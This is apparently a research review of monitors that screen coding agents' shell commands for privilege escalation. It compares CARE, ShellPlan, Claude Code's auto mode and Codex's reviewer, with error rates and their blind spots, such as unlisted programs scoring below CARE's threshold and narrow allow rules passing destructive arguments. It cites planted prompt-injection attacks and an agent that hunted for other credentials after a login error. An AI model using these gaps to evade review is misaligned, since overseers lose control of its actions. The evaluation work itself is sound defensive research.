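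aegish itself can treat installation either way. Bergman wrote optional additions to the instructions for different kinds of user. The one for system administrators lists installing software with apt under sudo as routine work to allow, and the one for restricted users calls for blocking package managers altogether. The benchmark used neither. The right verdict on an installation depends on who is asking as well as on what the command can do, and a test that supplies only the command can't measure both.

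### From catalogue examples to everyday commands

A monitor that catches 97% of these commands has shown a narrower skill than recognizing escalation in ordinary work, because its instructions described what to look for. The rules in those instructions correspond closely to the catalogue's categories, and the worked examples include shells started from vim and awk, two programs in GTFOBins. A model may also remember a distinctive command from training, even when the file names are new. Bergman reports no comparison with shorter or vaguer instructions, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a model would notice these dangers without those rules and examples. He also notes that the set contains only known patterns and no commands written to evade a reviewer.

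The largest category contains 264 commands that start a shell. aegish blocks such commands because a user inside a new shell could run anything without aegish checking it, which the instructions label the most critical threat. But a shell that runs with the user's own rights gives the user no new rights over the machine, so this category mainly tests whether a model detects an escape from supervision. Although that matters for coding agents too, a model could do well on all 264 commands without being able to identify which commands lead to root.

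The harmless set is too easy to be a good counterpart to the dangerous one. Bergman excluded commands that matched his blocking rules and others that looked destructive, which removed much of the ambiguous material. Most of what remained was trivial, such as listing a folder or viewing a project's history, and only 4.2% of the commands contained a term related to security. He calls the set saturated, meaning the models did so well that it barely distinguishes them, and recommends adding innocent uses of the catalogue's own programs. Without these, the acceptance rates of 96.8% and above are weak evidence about false alarms during real administration.

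About 61% of the few false alarms involved graphical programs, including file managers, web browsers and text editors. Sonnet 4.5 blocked a file manager because it could open a terminal and run commands that aegish would never check. The benchmark scored this as an error, and a monitor that refused to open a file manager would be intolerable in practice, but Sonnet was right about what the program can do.

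An editor raises the same problem. If the monitor approves a plain command to open a file, nothing done inside the editor produces another command to review. Bergman recognized this and added a safeguard based on Landlock, a Linux kernel security feature, that stops approved programs from starting a shell. Like sudo's own restriction on editors, the safeguard doesn't limit which files those programs write. Judging the opening command more accurately would not solve this unless the monitor blocked every command to open an editor with root privileges.

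The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about two of the three everyday cases. It leaves out the sudo category, which contains the editor case, and the catalogue it draws on has no entry for the usual ways of joining the docker group. It covers the third case, package installation, with seven commands whose labels are doubtful.

### Reruns on newer models

All nine models that Bergman tested now have more capable successors, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models, so the low scores in the "command" category may be out of date. *CARE* (2026), a later work on checking agents' shell commands before they run, also cites GTFOBins.

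Anyone who repeats the test will face more safety filters than Bergman did. Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty reply in his test, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 among the newer models with classifiers that can decline a request. These classifiers cover cyber harm, among other categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger them. A monitor is likely to set off such false alarms because its job is to read suspicious commands.

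Bergman ran his benchmark in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that, by default, a refused test item typically scores zero and looks the same as a failure. Testers can have Inspect report refusals as errors instead. They can also have it send refused requests to an older Claude model, although Haiku 5.5 doesn't support this. A score that includes fallback answers would describe two models together, so a fair rerun would have to report which one gave each verdict.

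## Language model review compared with rules and parsers

Bergman's benchmark tested language models alone, so it can't show whether rules would have done as well on the same commands. Rules are faster and cheaper, so a monitor is only worth having if it recognizes something they miss. Two papers from 2026 test monitors alongside other defences. *CARE*, from July, adds a language model to a rule-based checker and compares the combination with guards that use only a model. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) put a language model and two rule-based checkers in front of working agents and counted the attacks that got through. Neither paper treats privilege escalation as a separate category, so the evidence on it is part of broader results.

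### How CARE scores a command

CARE reviews each command just before it runs. It is given the command, the project's location and some read-only information about files. It isn't given the user's request or the conversation, so it can't account for whether the user authorized the command.

CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form, which undoes wrappers and simple disguises. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

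- **Structure** measures risky constructions, such as feeding one program's output to an interpreter.
- **Meaning** depends mainly on the program's name. A list of about 250 names sorts programs into nine risk classes, from 0 for those that only read to 1 for those that destroy data.
- **Paths** depends on where the command acts. Reading a system configuration file scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70, while touching a file of secrets scores at least 0.85 either way.
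- **Patterns** comes from 139 rules for known misuses: 92 based on MITRE ATT&CK, 31 on GTFOBins and 16 written by hand. A match with a MITRE rule counts for the most and a match with a handwritten rule for the least.

The total is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those values it is uncertain, but it still denies some commands without consulting the model. It does so when a strong catalogue rule matches, when the command writes to a protected place or touches secrets, or when the program belongs to a high-risk class and has a meaning score of at least 0.70. Only the remaining commands go to a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B, which receives the score and the evidence behind it, with instructions to block when in doubt. (Claude Code's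 auto mode also reviews in two stages, but uses a language model for both.)

In one of CARE's examples, a command copies files to another machine. The copying program has a meaning score of 0.40, and a rule for transfers between machines gives a pattern score of 0.75. The other two scores are zero. The combined score of 0.345 is just below the threshold for denial, so CARE consults the model, which recognizes the command as a routine deployment and allows it.

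For some dual-use programs, CARE checks the arguments as well as the name. Separate rules for chmod, dd, Docker, find, sed, tar and a few scripting languages raise the score when the arguments point to a dangerous use. The Docker rule checks for containers with special privileges or access to the host's files, so starting an ordinary test database shouldn't trigger it.

CARE treats sudo much more crudely. It puts the program in the class for privileges and permissions, with a meaning score of 0.75. That contributes 0.225 to the total, which is in the uncertain range, but 0.75 is also above the 0.70 cut-off for high-risk classes. By the published scores, CARE therefore denies every command that starts with sudo, without calling the model. It would block both a developer installing a well-known library and an agent joining the docker group. All three everyday cases would count as detections,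 although CARE would have matched only the word sudo.

CARE can also make the opposite error and allow a harmful command that runs an unfamiliar program. A program missing from the list gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds only 0.105 to the total. Unless another score raises the total, CARE allows the command, again without calling the model.

### The three verdicts that the model changed

The main test of CARE has 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Most of the dangerous ones come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attackers' techniques. Most of the harmless ones come from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. Another 1,313 commands from the same pool were used for tuning, and no template had variants in both sets.

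*CARE* reports its results mainly as F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of blocked commands that were dangerous). A guard therefore scores well only if both are high.

| Version of CARE | Dangerous commands caught (of 220) | Harmless commands blocked (of 329) | False-positive rate | F1 | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 167 | 6 | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
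| Rules and model | 167 | 3 | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

The gain of 0.65 points comes from three harmless file transfer commands that the rules had blocked and the model released. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The detection rate stayed at 75.9%.

Adding a model could not have raised recall, because the rules-only version blocks every command in the uncertain range and a model can only release some of them. Of the 117 uncertain commands, the rules settled 94 and the other 23 went to the model, which blocked 20. The 53 dangerous commands that CARE missed all scored below 0.15, so they never reached the model. Even a perfect model could only have removed the six false alarms, which would have raised F1 to 86.3%. The small gain is therefore very weak evidence about whether a language model can recognize a dangerous command.

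A wider uncertain range would have tested the model's judgment better. When the lower threshold dropped from 0.15 to 0.10, the rules alone caught 213 of the 220 dangerous commands but blocked 76 of the 329 harmless ones. The rules can't tell apart the 46 dangerous commands and 70 harmless ones that fall between the two thresholds. A monitor that could separate them would be useful, but *CARE* doesn't report how well a model judges that group.

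In another test, adding the model to CARE's rules let more harmful commands run. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to prompts asking for attacks, and the commands each guard allowed were run in an isolated container. With no guard, 74.8% of the 600 ran successfully. CARE's rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, but with the model added it was 52.5%, or 91 more commands than with the rules alone. One likely reason is that the same model wrote the commands and judged them. If so, a coding agent and its monitor probably shouldn't be the same model, though *CARE* didn't test a different judge in its system.

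### Guards that use only a model

*CARE* also tests guards that send every command to a language model. Two use Qwen3-Coder-30B, one with a list of seven kinds of danger to look for and the other with a general instruction to follow safety guidelines. A third, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, prompts the same model with a yes-or-no question. The other three are safety classifiers from IBM, Meta and OpenAI.

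The table shows results for the main test and a smaller one, which pairs 69 GTFOBins examples with 69 harmless commands. CARE's rules came from GTFOBins entries for other programs, so the smaller test shows how well each guard handles programs that its rules weren't written for. The smaller test's counts are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Guard | Detection rate, main test | False-positive rate, main test | GTFOBins examples caught (of 69) | Harmless commands blocked (of 69) | Mean delay, main test |
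|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, rules alone | 75.9% | 1.8% | 41 | 11 | 0.3 ms |
| CARE, rules and model | 75.9% | 0.9% | 41 | 9 | 2.3 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder, list of dangers | 67.3% | 11.2% | 61 | 16 | 46 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder, general instruction | 63.2% | 17.0% | 62 | 22 | 48 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 58.2% | 7.6% | 53 | 17 | 95 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 82.3% | 45.9% | 65 | 42 | 17 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 39.5% | 1.2% | 45 | 4 | 50 ms |
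| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 30.0% | 1.8% | 25 | 6 | 460 ms |

On the main test, CARE detected more than the Qwen3-Coder judge and raised fewer false alarms. On the catalogue examples, the judge caught 61 and CARE caught 41, but the judge also blocked more harmless commands. Llama Guard caught more of the catalogue examples than CARE and blocked fewer harmless commands.

CARE probably had an advantage on the main test because two thirds of its rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, and 137 of the 220 dangerous commands carry MITRE technique labels. That advantage shrinks on unfamiliar programs, where the model's general knowledge of Unix seems to matter more. The ranking changed again on 123 snippets of published exploit code. A list of 22 simple text patterns had the highest F1 of any guard there (81.5%), because exploit authors reuse the same destructive phrases. The results depend about as much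 on the choice of test commands as on the choice of guard.

These figures understate what current monitors can do. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a small model, and it had to answer in one word. The stronger models that Bergman tested with much longer instructions mostly caught more than 90% of their catalogue examples, though on a different set of commands. The safety classifiers had an even harder task, because they were built to judge text and *CARE* gave them no instructions about shell commands. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-OSS-Safeguard a written policy and asked it whether particular people had permission for particular actions, such as a refund or a software release. The model judged all 160 cases correctly, so its poor result in *CARE*'s test may well come from the missing instructions.

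### The evidence on escalation

The category in *CARE* closest to privilege escalation is permission broadening, which covers 34 of the 220 dangerous commands, though loosening a file's permissions may not give anyone root. CARE caught 24 of the 34 and the Qwen3-Coder judge caught 22. Granite Guardian caught 30, but it also blocked nearly half of all harmless commands. The two-command difference between CARE and the Qwen3-Coder judge is too small to favour either approach, and *CARE* describes its category labels as approximate.

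The model did clearly better than the rules on the 69 catalogue examples, which are closer to this report's subject. But *CARE* doesn't separate the examples by the rights each program runs with. As in Bergman's benchmark, the count can therefore mix real escalation with cases where a user starts a shell with only their own rights.

The false-positive rates are even less informative about escalation, because the harmless commands in the catalogue test exclude sudo. The main test can't contain many harmless sudo commands either. If CARE denies all of them, as its scores imply, its three false alarms mean that at most three of the 329 harmless commands started with sudo. Its 0.91% false-positive rate therefore comes from a test that left out almost all the legitimate administrative commands that CARE would wrongly deny.

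CARE's fixed rule against the word "sudo" also affects its estimate for everyday use. *CARE* assumes that 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous and estimates that the system would catch 76 of the 100, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 safe commands. At the rates in the table, the Qwen3-Coder judge would catch 67 and wrongly block about 1,100. On a machine where developers often use sudo, CARE's 90 could rise a lot, while the judge's figure might not, because the judge has no such rule.

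### Checking a verdict against what the command did

Li runs the commands, which avoids arguments over how to label them. Each command goes to a product's own checker, which allows it, denies it or asks the developer. The standard Linux shell also runs it in an isolated container, where monitors record the programs that start and the files that change. Li counts a violation if the checker allowed the command and its recorded effects break the policy, so a command that looks alarming but does nothing forbidden doesn't count.

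This is a stronger basis for a label than a catalogue entry, although it still holds only for the state of one machine.

Li tested the checkers of eight coding agents, including Codex but not Claude Code. All eight checkers are rule-based. After checking a command, they pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again. A checker can make mistakes if it divides the text into commands differently from the shell. Li found such errors, reported them to the agents' makers in November 2026 and withheld the details an attacker would need.

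Checkers can also make errors when they parse a command correctly. Li gave the checkers a read-only policy, which permitted 18 programs for inspecting files and a few similar commands. Li then tested them on 55 commands that used only permitted programs, each with arguments that made the program change a file or start another program. Of the eight checkers, one allowed 9 of these commands, another allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47.

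### Program names and arguments

A list of read-only programs is based on what people usually do with them. Someone might use a program every day to sort lines of text and never need its option to save the result to a file. A search tool may be able to run a helper program on each file before searching it. These documented features have legitimate uses, but the command starts with the same program name whether or not someone uses them, so a rule that approves the name also approves the features.

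Better parsing doesn't solve this. An early version of ShellPlan, Li's own checker, had no rules about arguments and allowed 32 of the 55 commands. Listing the bad arguments isn't enough either, since the checker that allowed 20 of the commands already had special safeguards for 15 programs. Lists of forbidden commands also have gaps. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) examined 1,709 real lists. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it missed at least one command that could perform it, partly because they left out multi-purpose commands with harmless uses.

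In Li's tests, a harmful command changes a file or runs a forbidden program with the rights of the account the agent already uses. None of the tests checks whether a command leads to root access. Under sudo, the same gap could allow escalation, as it does when an editor runs as root. Li's results suggest that a checker that judges commands by name would miss such cases, but they don't measure this.

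ShellPlan is stricter and uses no language model. For each of about 20 programs, it accepts only the arguments on a list. It parses the command once and runs the parsed version directly, so no shell can interpret the text differently. It allowed none of the 4,174 cases in six sets of attacks, which include the 55 above.

ShellPlan has no such list for editors, package managers or Docker. Under a read-only policy, it would refer all three everyday cases to the developer without recognizing any particular danger in them. If the developer's own policy permitted one of those programs, ShellPlan would run it with no guarantee about its effects.

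### Attacks stopped and work completed

Li then tested agents under four arrangements: no guard, a rule-based checker from one of the eight products, a language model judge (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run remotely), and ShellPlan. Six frontier models and four smaller ones served as the agent. Each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones under every arrangement, for 760 runs in total. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that a guard referred to the developer didn't run.

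| Guard | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Product's rule-based checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The judge was far better than the product's checker at stopping attacks and slightly better at leaving harmless work alone. This is some of the best evidence that a language model can notice harmful uses of familiar programs that a list of approved names would allow. Li doesn't report the judge's reasons, so the judge may sometimes have reacted to something suspicious in the command without knowing what the program would do with it. Every guard in this test had an explicit rule against sudo, so the six successful attacks can't be used to estimate how often a judge would miss an escalation through sudo.

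ShellPlan's perfect score also calls for some caution. Li designed both ShellPlan and the test, and before running it fixed 14 security defects found in two earlier rounds of review. The 90 runs repeat the same nine attacks across ten models, so they are not independent trials. Even if they were, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap slightly, at 3.1% to 13.8% for the judge and 0% to 4.1% for ShellPlan.

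The judge in Li's test added about six seconds to a typical task. The median total review time per task was 6,062 milliseconds for tasks in which the agent ran at least one shell command, and 5,848 milliseconds for all 190 runs, including those with nothing to review. The judge in CARE's test took only about 46 milliseconds per command because it was a small model that answered in one word and ran on a local server with four powerful graphics processors. The delay therefore depends heavily on which model a company uses and where it runs. Neither paper reports the judge's financial cost.

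### The cost to useful work

Most of the work lost under ShellPlan came from four of the ten harmless tasks, which were designed to expose its limits and called for shell features it doesn't support. Agents completed 25 of 40 runs of these tasks with ShellPlan and 37 of 40 with the judge. On the six ordinary development tasks, they completed 49 of 60 runs with ShellPlan and 50 of 60 with the judge. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their ordinary runs under ShellPlan, while the four smaller models completed 13 of 24. ShellPlan refused at least one command in 54 of the 100 harmless runs, but the agents still finished 36 of those, usually by rewriting the command.

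On recorded agent sessions, the number of read-only steps ShellPlan allowed depended on how the agent wrote its commands. ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 in one collection but none of 108 in another, because that agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan can't follow. A developer would find the second result unbearable, although its cause is a small missing feature unrelated to security.

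A model-based guard tends to disrupt harmless work more gradually, because a false-positive rate that looks tolerable for one command adds up over a task with many. *CARE* tested this with 300 harmless tasks in which the agent had up to five turns. The agent completed 65.3% of them both without a guard and with CARE, but 57.7% with the Qwen3-Coder judge, which blocked 176 commands.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that having a separate model review an agent's permission requests reduced harm but also left more of the task undone. They planted misleading instructions in project files and tool responses, then measured the harm done and the share of the task's requirements that the agent met. With automatic approval, 95.6% of the attack checks showed harm and the agent met 95.4% of the requirements. With the reviewer, the figures were 29.2% and 77.1%. Lists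 of permitted commands cut attack success by 48.1 percentage points and reduced the requirements met by only 1.5 points. But each defence was tested on different tasks, so these results don't show that lists are better than a reviewer. The attacks included deleting data and uploading credentials, and the results don't isolate attempts to gain root.

Language model reviewers sometimes block work because of formatting errors that have little to do with their judgment. In the permission test, Jing and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for a structured explanation with each verdict, and it gave no usable answer in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action and looked like a refusal. Once the software forced the model to follow the required format, every answer was usable.

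Adding a second reviewer can also block many permitted requests. On 1,215 questions about formal access policies, a larger Qwen model wrongly approved one request. Jing and colleagues then required GPT-OSS-Safeguard to agree with every approval. This removed the error but also rejected 171 requests that the policies allowed.

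## Results from automated review in Claude Code

Li tested monitors in experiments, as did Zhu and colleagues. Claude Code's auto mode makes the same kind of decision for developers every day, and Anthropic has published its design and several of its error rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, partly because it caught far more dangerous commands in a study than 1,053 paid testers did.

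### What reaches the monitor

Many actions never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes the first of these steps that applies, with a few exceptions:

1. If one of the user's own rules covers the action, Claude Code follows the rule.
2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file in the project, Claude Code approves it.
3. Otherwise, the monitor reviews the action.

Most shell commands that change anything therefore go to the monitor, unless the user has written a rule that allows them. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had such a rule in June 2026, and that many of the rules allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Code run through an interpreter can do whatever the user's account can do, including calling sudo or Docker, so a rule like this would keep some of the most dangerous commands from reaching the monitor.

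Auto mode sets aside rules that allow every shell command, every command starting with an interpreter, or a package manager's "run" command, which starts scripts the project defines. Anthropic calls this a best effort and says any such list will be incomplete. The published list doesn't mention rules for sudo or Docker, though these can be just as broad.

Narrower rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, stay in force. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let a destructive argument through without review, the same weakness Li found in lists of approved programs. Users who don't mind the extra delay can have the monitor review nearly every shell command.

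### A quick check and a slower one

The monitor first gives a one-word answer, without reasoning step by step, on whether to block the action. It is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model rereads the same material, reasons about it, and gives the final verdict.

This saves money because most actions need only the quick check, and the slower one can reuse nearly all of the stored input. But reasoning can only clear actions that the quick check has flagged, so the quick check has to flag a dual-use command without reasoning about it. A model that knows what the docker group allows may well flag a command that joins it. Ordinary utilities that run other programs are harder to recognize as risky, and Bergman's nine models, which also answered without reasoning first, did worst on those.

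### Block rules, exceptions and consent

Both checks use the same written rules, which Anthropic arranges in four tiers:

- **Hard blocks** apply whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data out.
- **Soft blocks** cover destructive or risky actions that a user might legitimately want.
- **Exceptions** override soft blocks for particular routine actions.
- **Explicit user intent** overrides any soft blocks that remain.

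The soft blocks in Anthropic's published summary cover actions such as running freshly downloaded code, switching off a command's safety checks, and using credentials that belong to the machine rather than to the task. The soft block closest to privilege escalation is a rule against granting permissions in a cloud account or a code repository. The summary doesn't mention sudo or Unix groups. Anthropic says the monitor blocks anything that escalates beyond the user's request, so it might still block a command that adds a user to the docker group, but it would have to recognize the escalation without a rule that names it.

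One exception allows the agent to install packages that the project's own files already declare, which developers do routinely. It covers any declared package regardless of its contents, including packages with installation scripts. A project's list of libraries doesn't usually include system packages, so the exception probably doesn't cover one that the agent installs with apt under sudo. The monitor has to judge that command under its other rules.

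A user's message counts as explicit intent only if it directly describes the exact action. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. By that standard, a developer who writes "Set Docker up so I can stop typing sudo" hasn't authorized joining the docker group, because the request names neither the group nor the access that comes with it. Whether the request counts as explicit intent matters only if the monitor first decides that a soft block applies.

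When the monitor blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, which is usually just the name of the rule. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, so a false alarm tends to lead to one more attempt instead of ending the session. The user can also approve the action, but the approval normally covers only that action.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March 2026, unattended sessions ended at that point. Anthropic says that in current versions, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working.

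### Facts the monitor doesn't receive

The monitor reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions to Claude, and the agent's earlier actions, apart from simple lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. It removes the output because it may include instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file.

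In Anthropic's other tests, adding the explanations and the output made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

As a result, the monitor probably often lacks information about the agent's group memberships or sudo rights. Anthropic doesn't say this, and I infer it from the monitor's inputs, but Anthropic does describe a similar case. If the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the monitor receives the command but not its output. The same would apply to a command that lists the user's groups. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that some risky actions may get through when there isn't enough context about the user's environment.

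The missing facts matter more for some everyday commands than for others. A command that adds a user to the docker group includes the group's name, so a monitor that knows Unix well could recognize the danger from the text. But the text of a later Docker command doesn't show whether the service runs as root or in rootless mode. And when an agent opens an editor under sudo, the text doesn't show whether the developer could already run everything as root.

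Anthropic now gives the monitor some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks the state of the project's files and passes the result to the monitor. It also checks whether a code repository receiving an upload is public. The checks Anthropic describes don't cover groups or sudo rights, but administrators can describe their own setup to the monitor in plain prose, and could presumably include what the agent's account is allowed to do.

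These limits apply to reviews that Claude Code itself requests. In many newer sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the actions as part of the main model's requests, and those reviews may use different information.

### Error rates from March 2026

Anthropic published results on three sets of actions when it described the design:

| Set of actions | Number | What the rate measures | Quick check alone | Both checks |
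|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, an agent at Anthropic ran into a login error and started searching the machine for other credentials it could use.

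The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, which makes auto mode bearable to use, but it also causes most of the misses. Adding it raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%, so the quick check had flagged about three fifths of the missed actions, and the slower check's reasoning then allowed them. The same happened with about two thirds of the missed data leaks.

The 17% represents about nine misses in a very small set of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of the 52 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The figures are also dated, because the monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and the default for reviews that Claude Code requests is now Sonnet 5.

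Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The 17% miss rate therefore covers only dangers that somebody had already recognized. This limitation matters even more for dual-use commands, because if an agent ran an everyday command that gave it lasting root access and nobody noticed, that command could not have entered the set.

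Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% false-positive rate were administrative commands, such as installing a system package or editing a server's configuration. A developer who runs many of these commands may have a much higher share of their harmless commands blocked.

### Recognized dangers and misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent when it didn't cover the action. In one case, a user had written "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

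This is only weak evidence that the monitor would recognize privilege escalation. Anthropic's examples are force-pushes, deletions and changes to infrastructure, where the harm is fairly obvious from the command. Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined. If they were the nine or so from the real sessions, a majority could be as few as five.

An outside test suggests that consent is an even bigger problem when requests are vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine operations work in which the user's aim was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode's monitor reviewed 160 of them. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

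Automated review blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it checked, slightly less than its rate for harmless ones, so on this set a block was almost no evidence that an action was dangerous. The other 93 actions were edits to project files, which skip review. Counting them raises the miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%.

Ji and colleagues note that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They tested whether the agent stayed within its task, not whether it gained root access.

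### Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the monitor. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones got past the monitor. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a repository was public.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

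The result on the withheld attacks is more convincing than the combined rate, which includes attacks that Anthropic studied while making its changes. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also increased false alarms. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety, but there is no separate result for privilege escalation.

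Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or wait until somebody uses that change. Stepping in early blocks more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch the harm. Waiting looks like the worse choice for the docker group, because the command that adds a user to the group is the clearest sign of what is happening, and the Docker commands that follow may look like everyday development.

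METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in a separate three-week exercise in March 2026. It found several vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed.

### The cloud role that auto mode blocked

The clearest public example of auto mode stopping privilege escalation comes from inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role (a named set of permissions) that gave full administrative control over the account. Anthropic reports that auto mode detected the mismatch between the request and the role and blocked the action.

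This shows that the monitor can compare the rights an action grants with the rights a task needs, which is the comparison needed for the docker group. But the cloud case was easier. The user had asked for something narrow and specific, so there was little doubt about consent. Also, the whole purpose of a cloud role is to grant permissions, whereas people join the docker group for convenience. The case is also a single success that Anthropic chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how often the monitor misses similar cases.

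### OpenAI's figures for Codex Auto-review

OpenAI reported a 90.3% detection rate for Codex's monitor, which is a miss rate of 9.7%, compared with Anthropic's 17%. But OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so the figures don't show which monitor is better. Trębacz and colleagues don't give a separate result for weakened security settings, the cases closest to privilege escalation.

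They do report two other detection rates. The monitor denied 99.3% of synthetic cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload files. The rate dropped to 90.2% when they included other harms, such as destructive deletions. They explain that the monitor mostly allowed the added cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

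The monitor caught 96.1% of the recorded attacks in the hard version of MonitoringBench. An attack counts as caught if the monitor would reject at least one of its actions, which is easier than catching one particular command.

OpenAI's policy requires the monitor to block "broad or persistent security weakening". Permanent membership in the docker group arguably fits that description better than it fits anything in Anthropic's published summary. Codex's monitor also receives command output, so it is more likely to have information about which groups the user belongs to. These differences suggest that it would do somewhat better than Claude Code's monitor on the docker group, but no published result tests this.

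One study, commissioned by Anthropic, has compared the two products directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with instructions planted in material that the agent read. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's monitor.

Most of that gap probably comes from the agents rather than their monitors. Without a monitor, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. They succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time without review, and Codex's monitor prevented about two thirds of those successes. The attacks were meant to cause harms such as data theft and fraud, not to gain root access. OpenAI had also released a new version of its monitor by the time the results came out.

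### An outside figure for privilege escalation

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a miss rate for privilege escalation, but an outside test from October 2026 separates privilege escalation from other harms. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which a reasonable-looking request can lead a coding agent to cause harm. SABER classes 74 of the tasks as privilege escalation. In one, the harmful act is giving a program file some of root's powers, known as "capabilities", which GTFOBins also tracks.

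They compared auto mode with several alternatives, including Caper, a system of their own that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a language model what changed. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm:

| Approval system | Privilege escalation tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| CARE | 8.6% | 15.0% |
| YoloFS, which never blocks a command | 8.6% | 21.2% |
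| Claude Code's auto mode | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Caper | 4.3% | 6.7% |

The escalation figures are based on very few cases. About 70 of those tasks received a verdict under every system, so 14.3% is about ten harmful outcomes and 8.6% is about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that the monitor caused the difference. The run without approval used SABER's own software, while auto mode ran inside Claude Code. YoloFS also ran inside Claude Code and had the same 8.6% rate without blocking anything. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent undo the damage. That may have helped, but so may something else about Claude Code.

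The 8.6% figure is also not a miss rate, because the agent did no harm in about 60 of the 70 tasks even without approval, so the monitor often had nothing to catch. Wu and colleagues replaced Anthropic's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so they tested auto mode's rules and procedure but not the model Anthropic uses.

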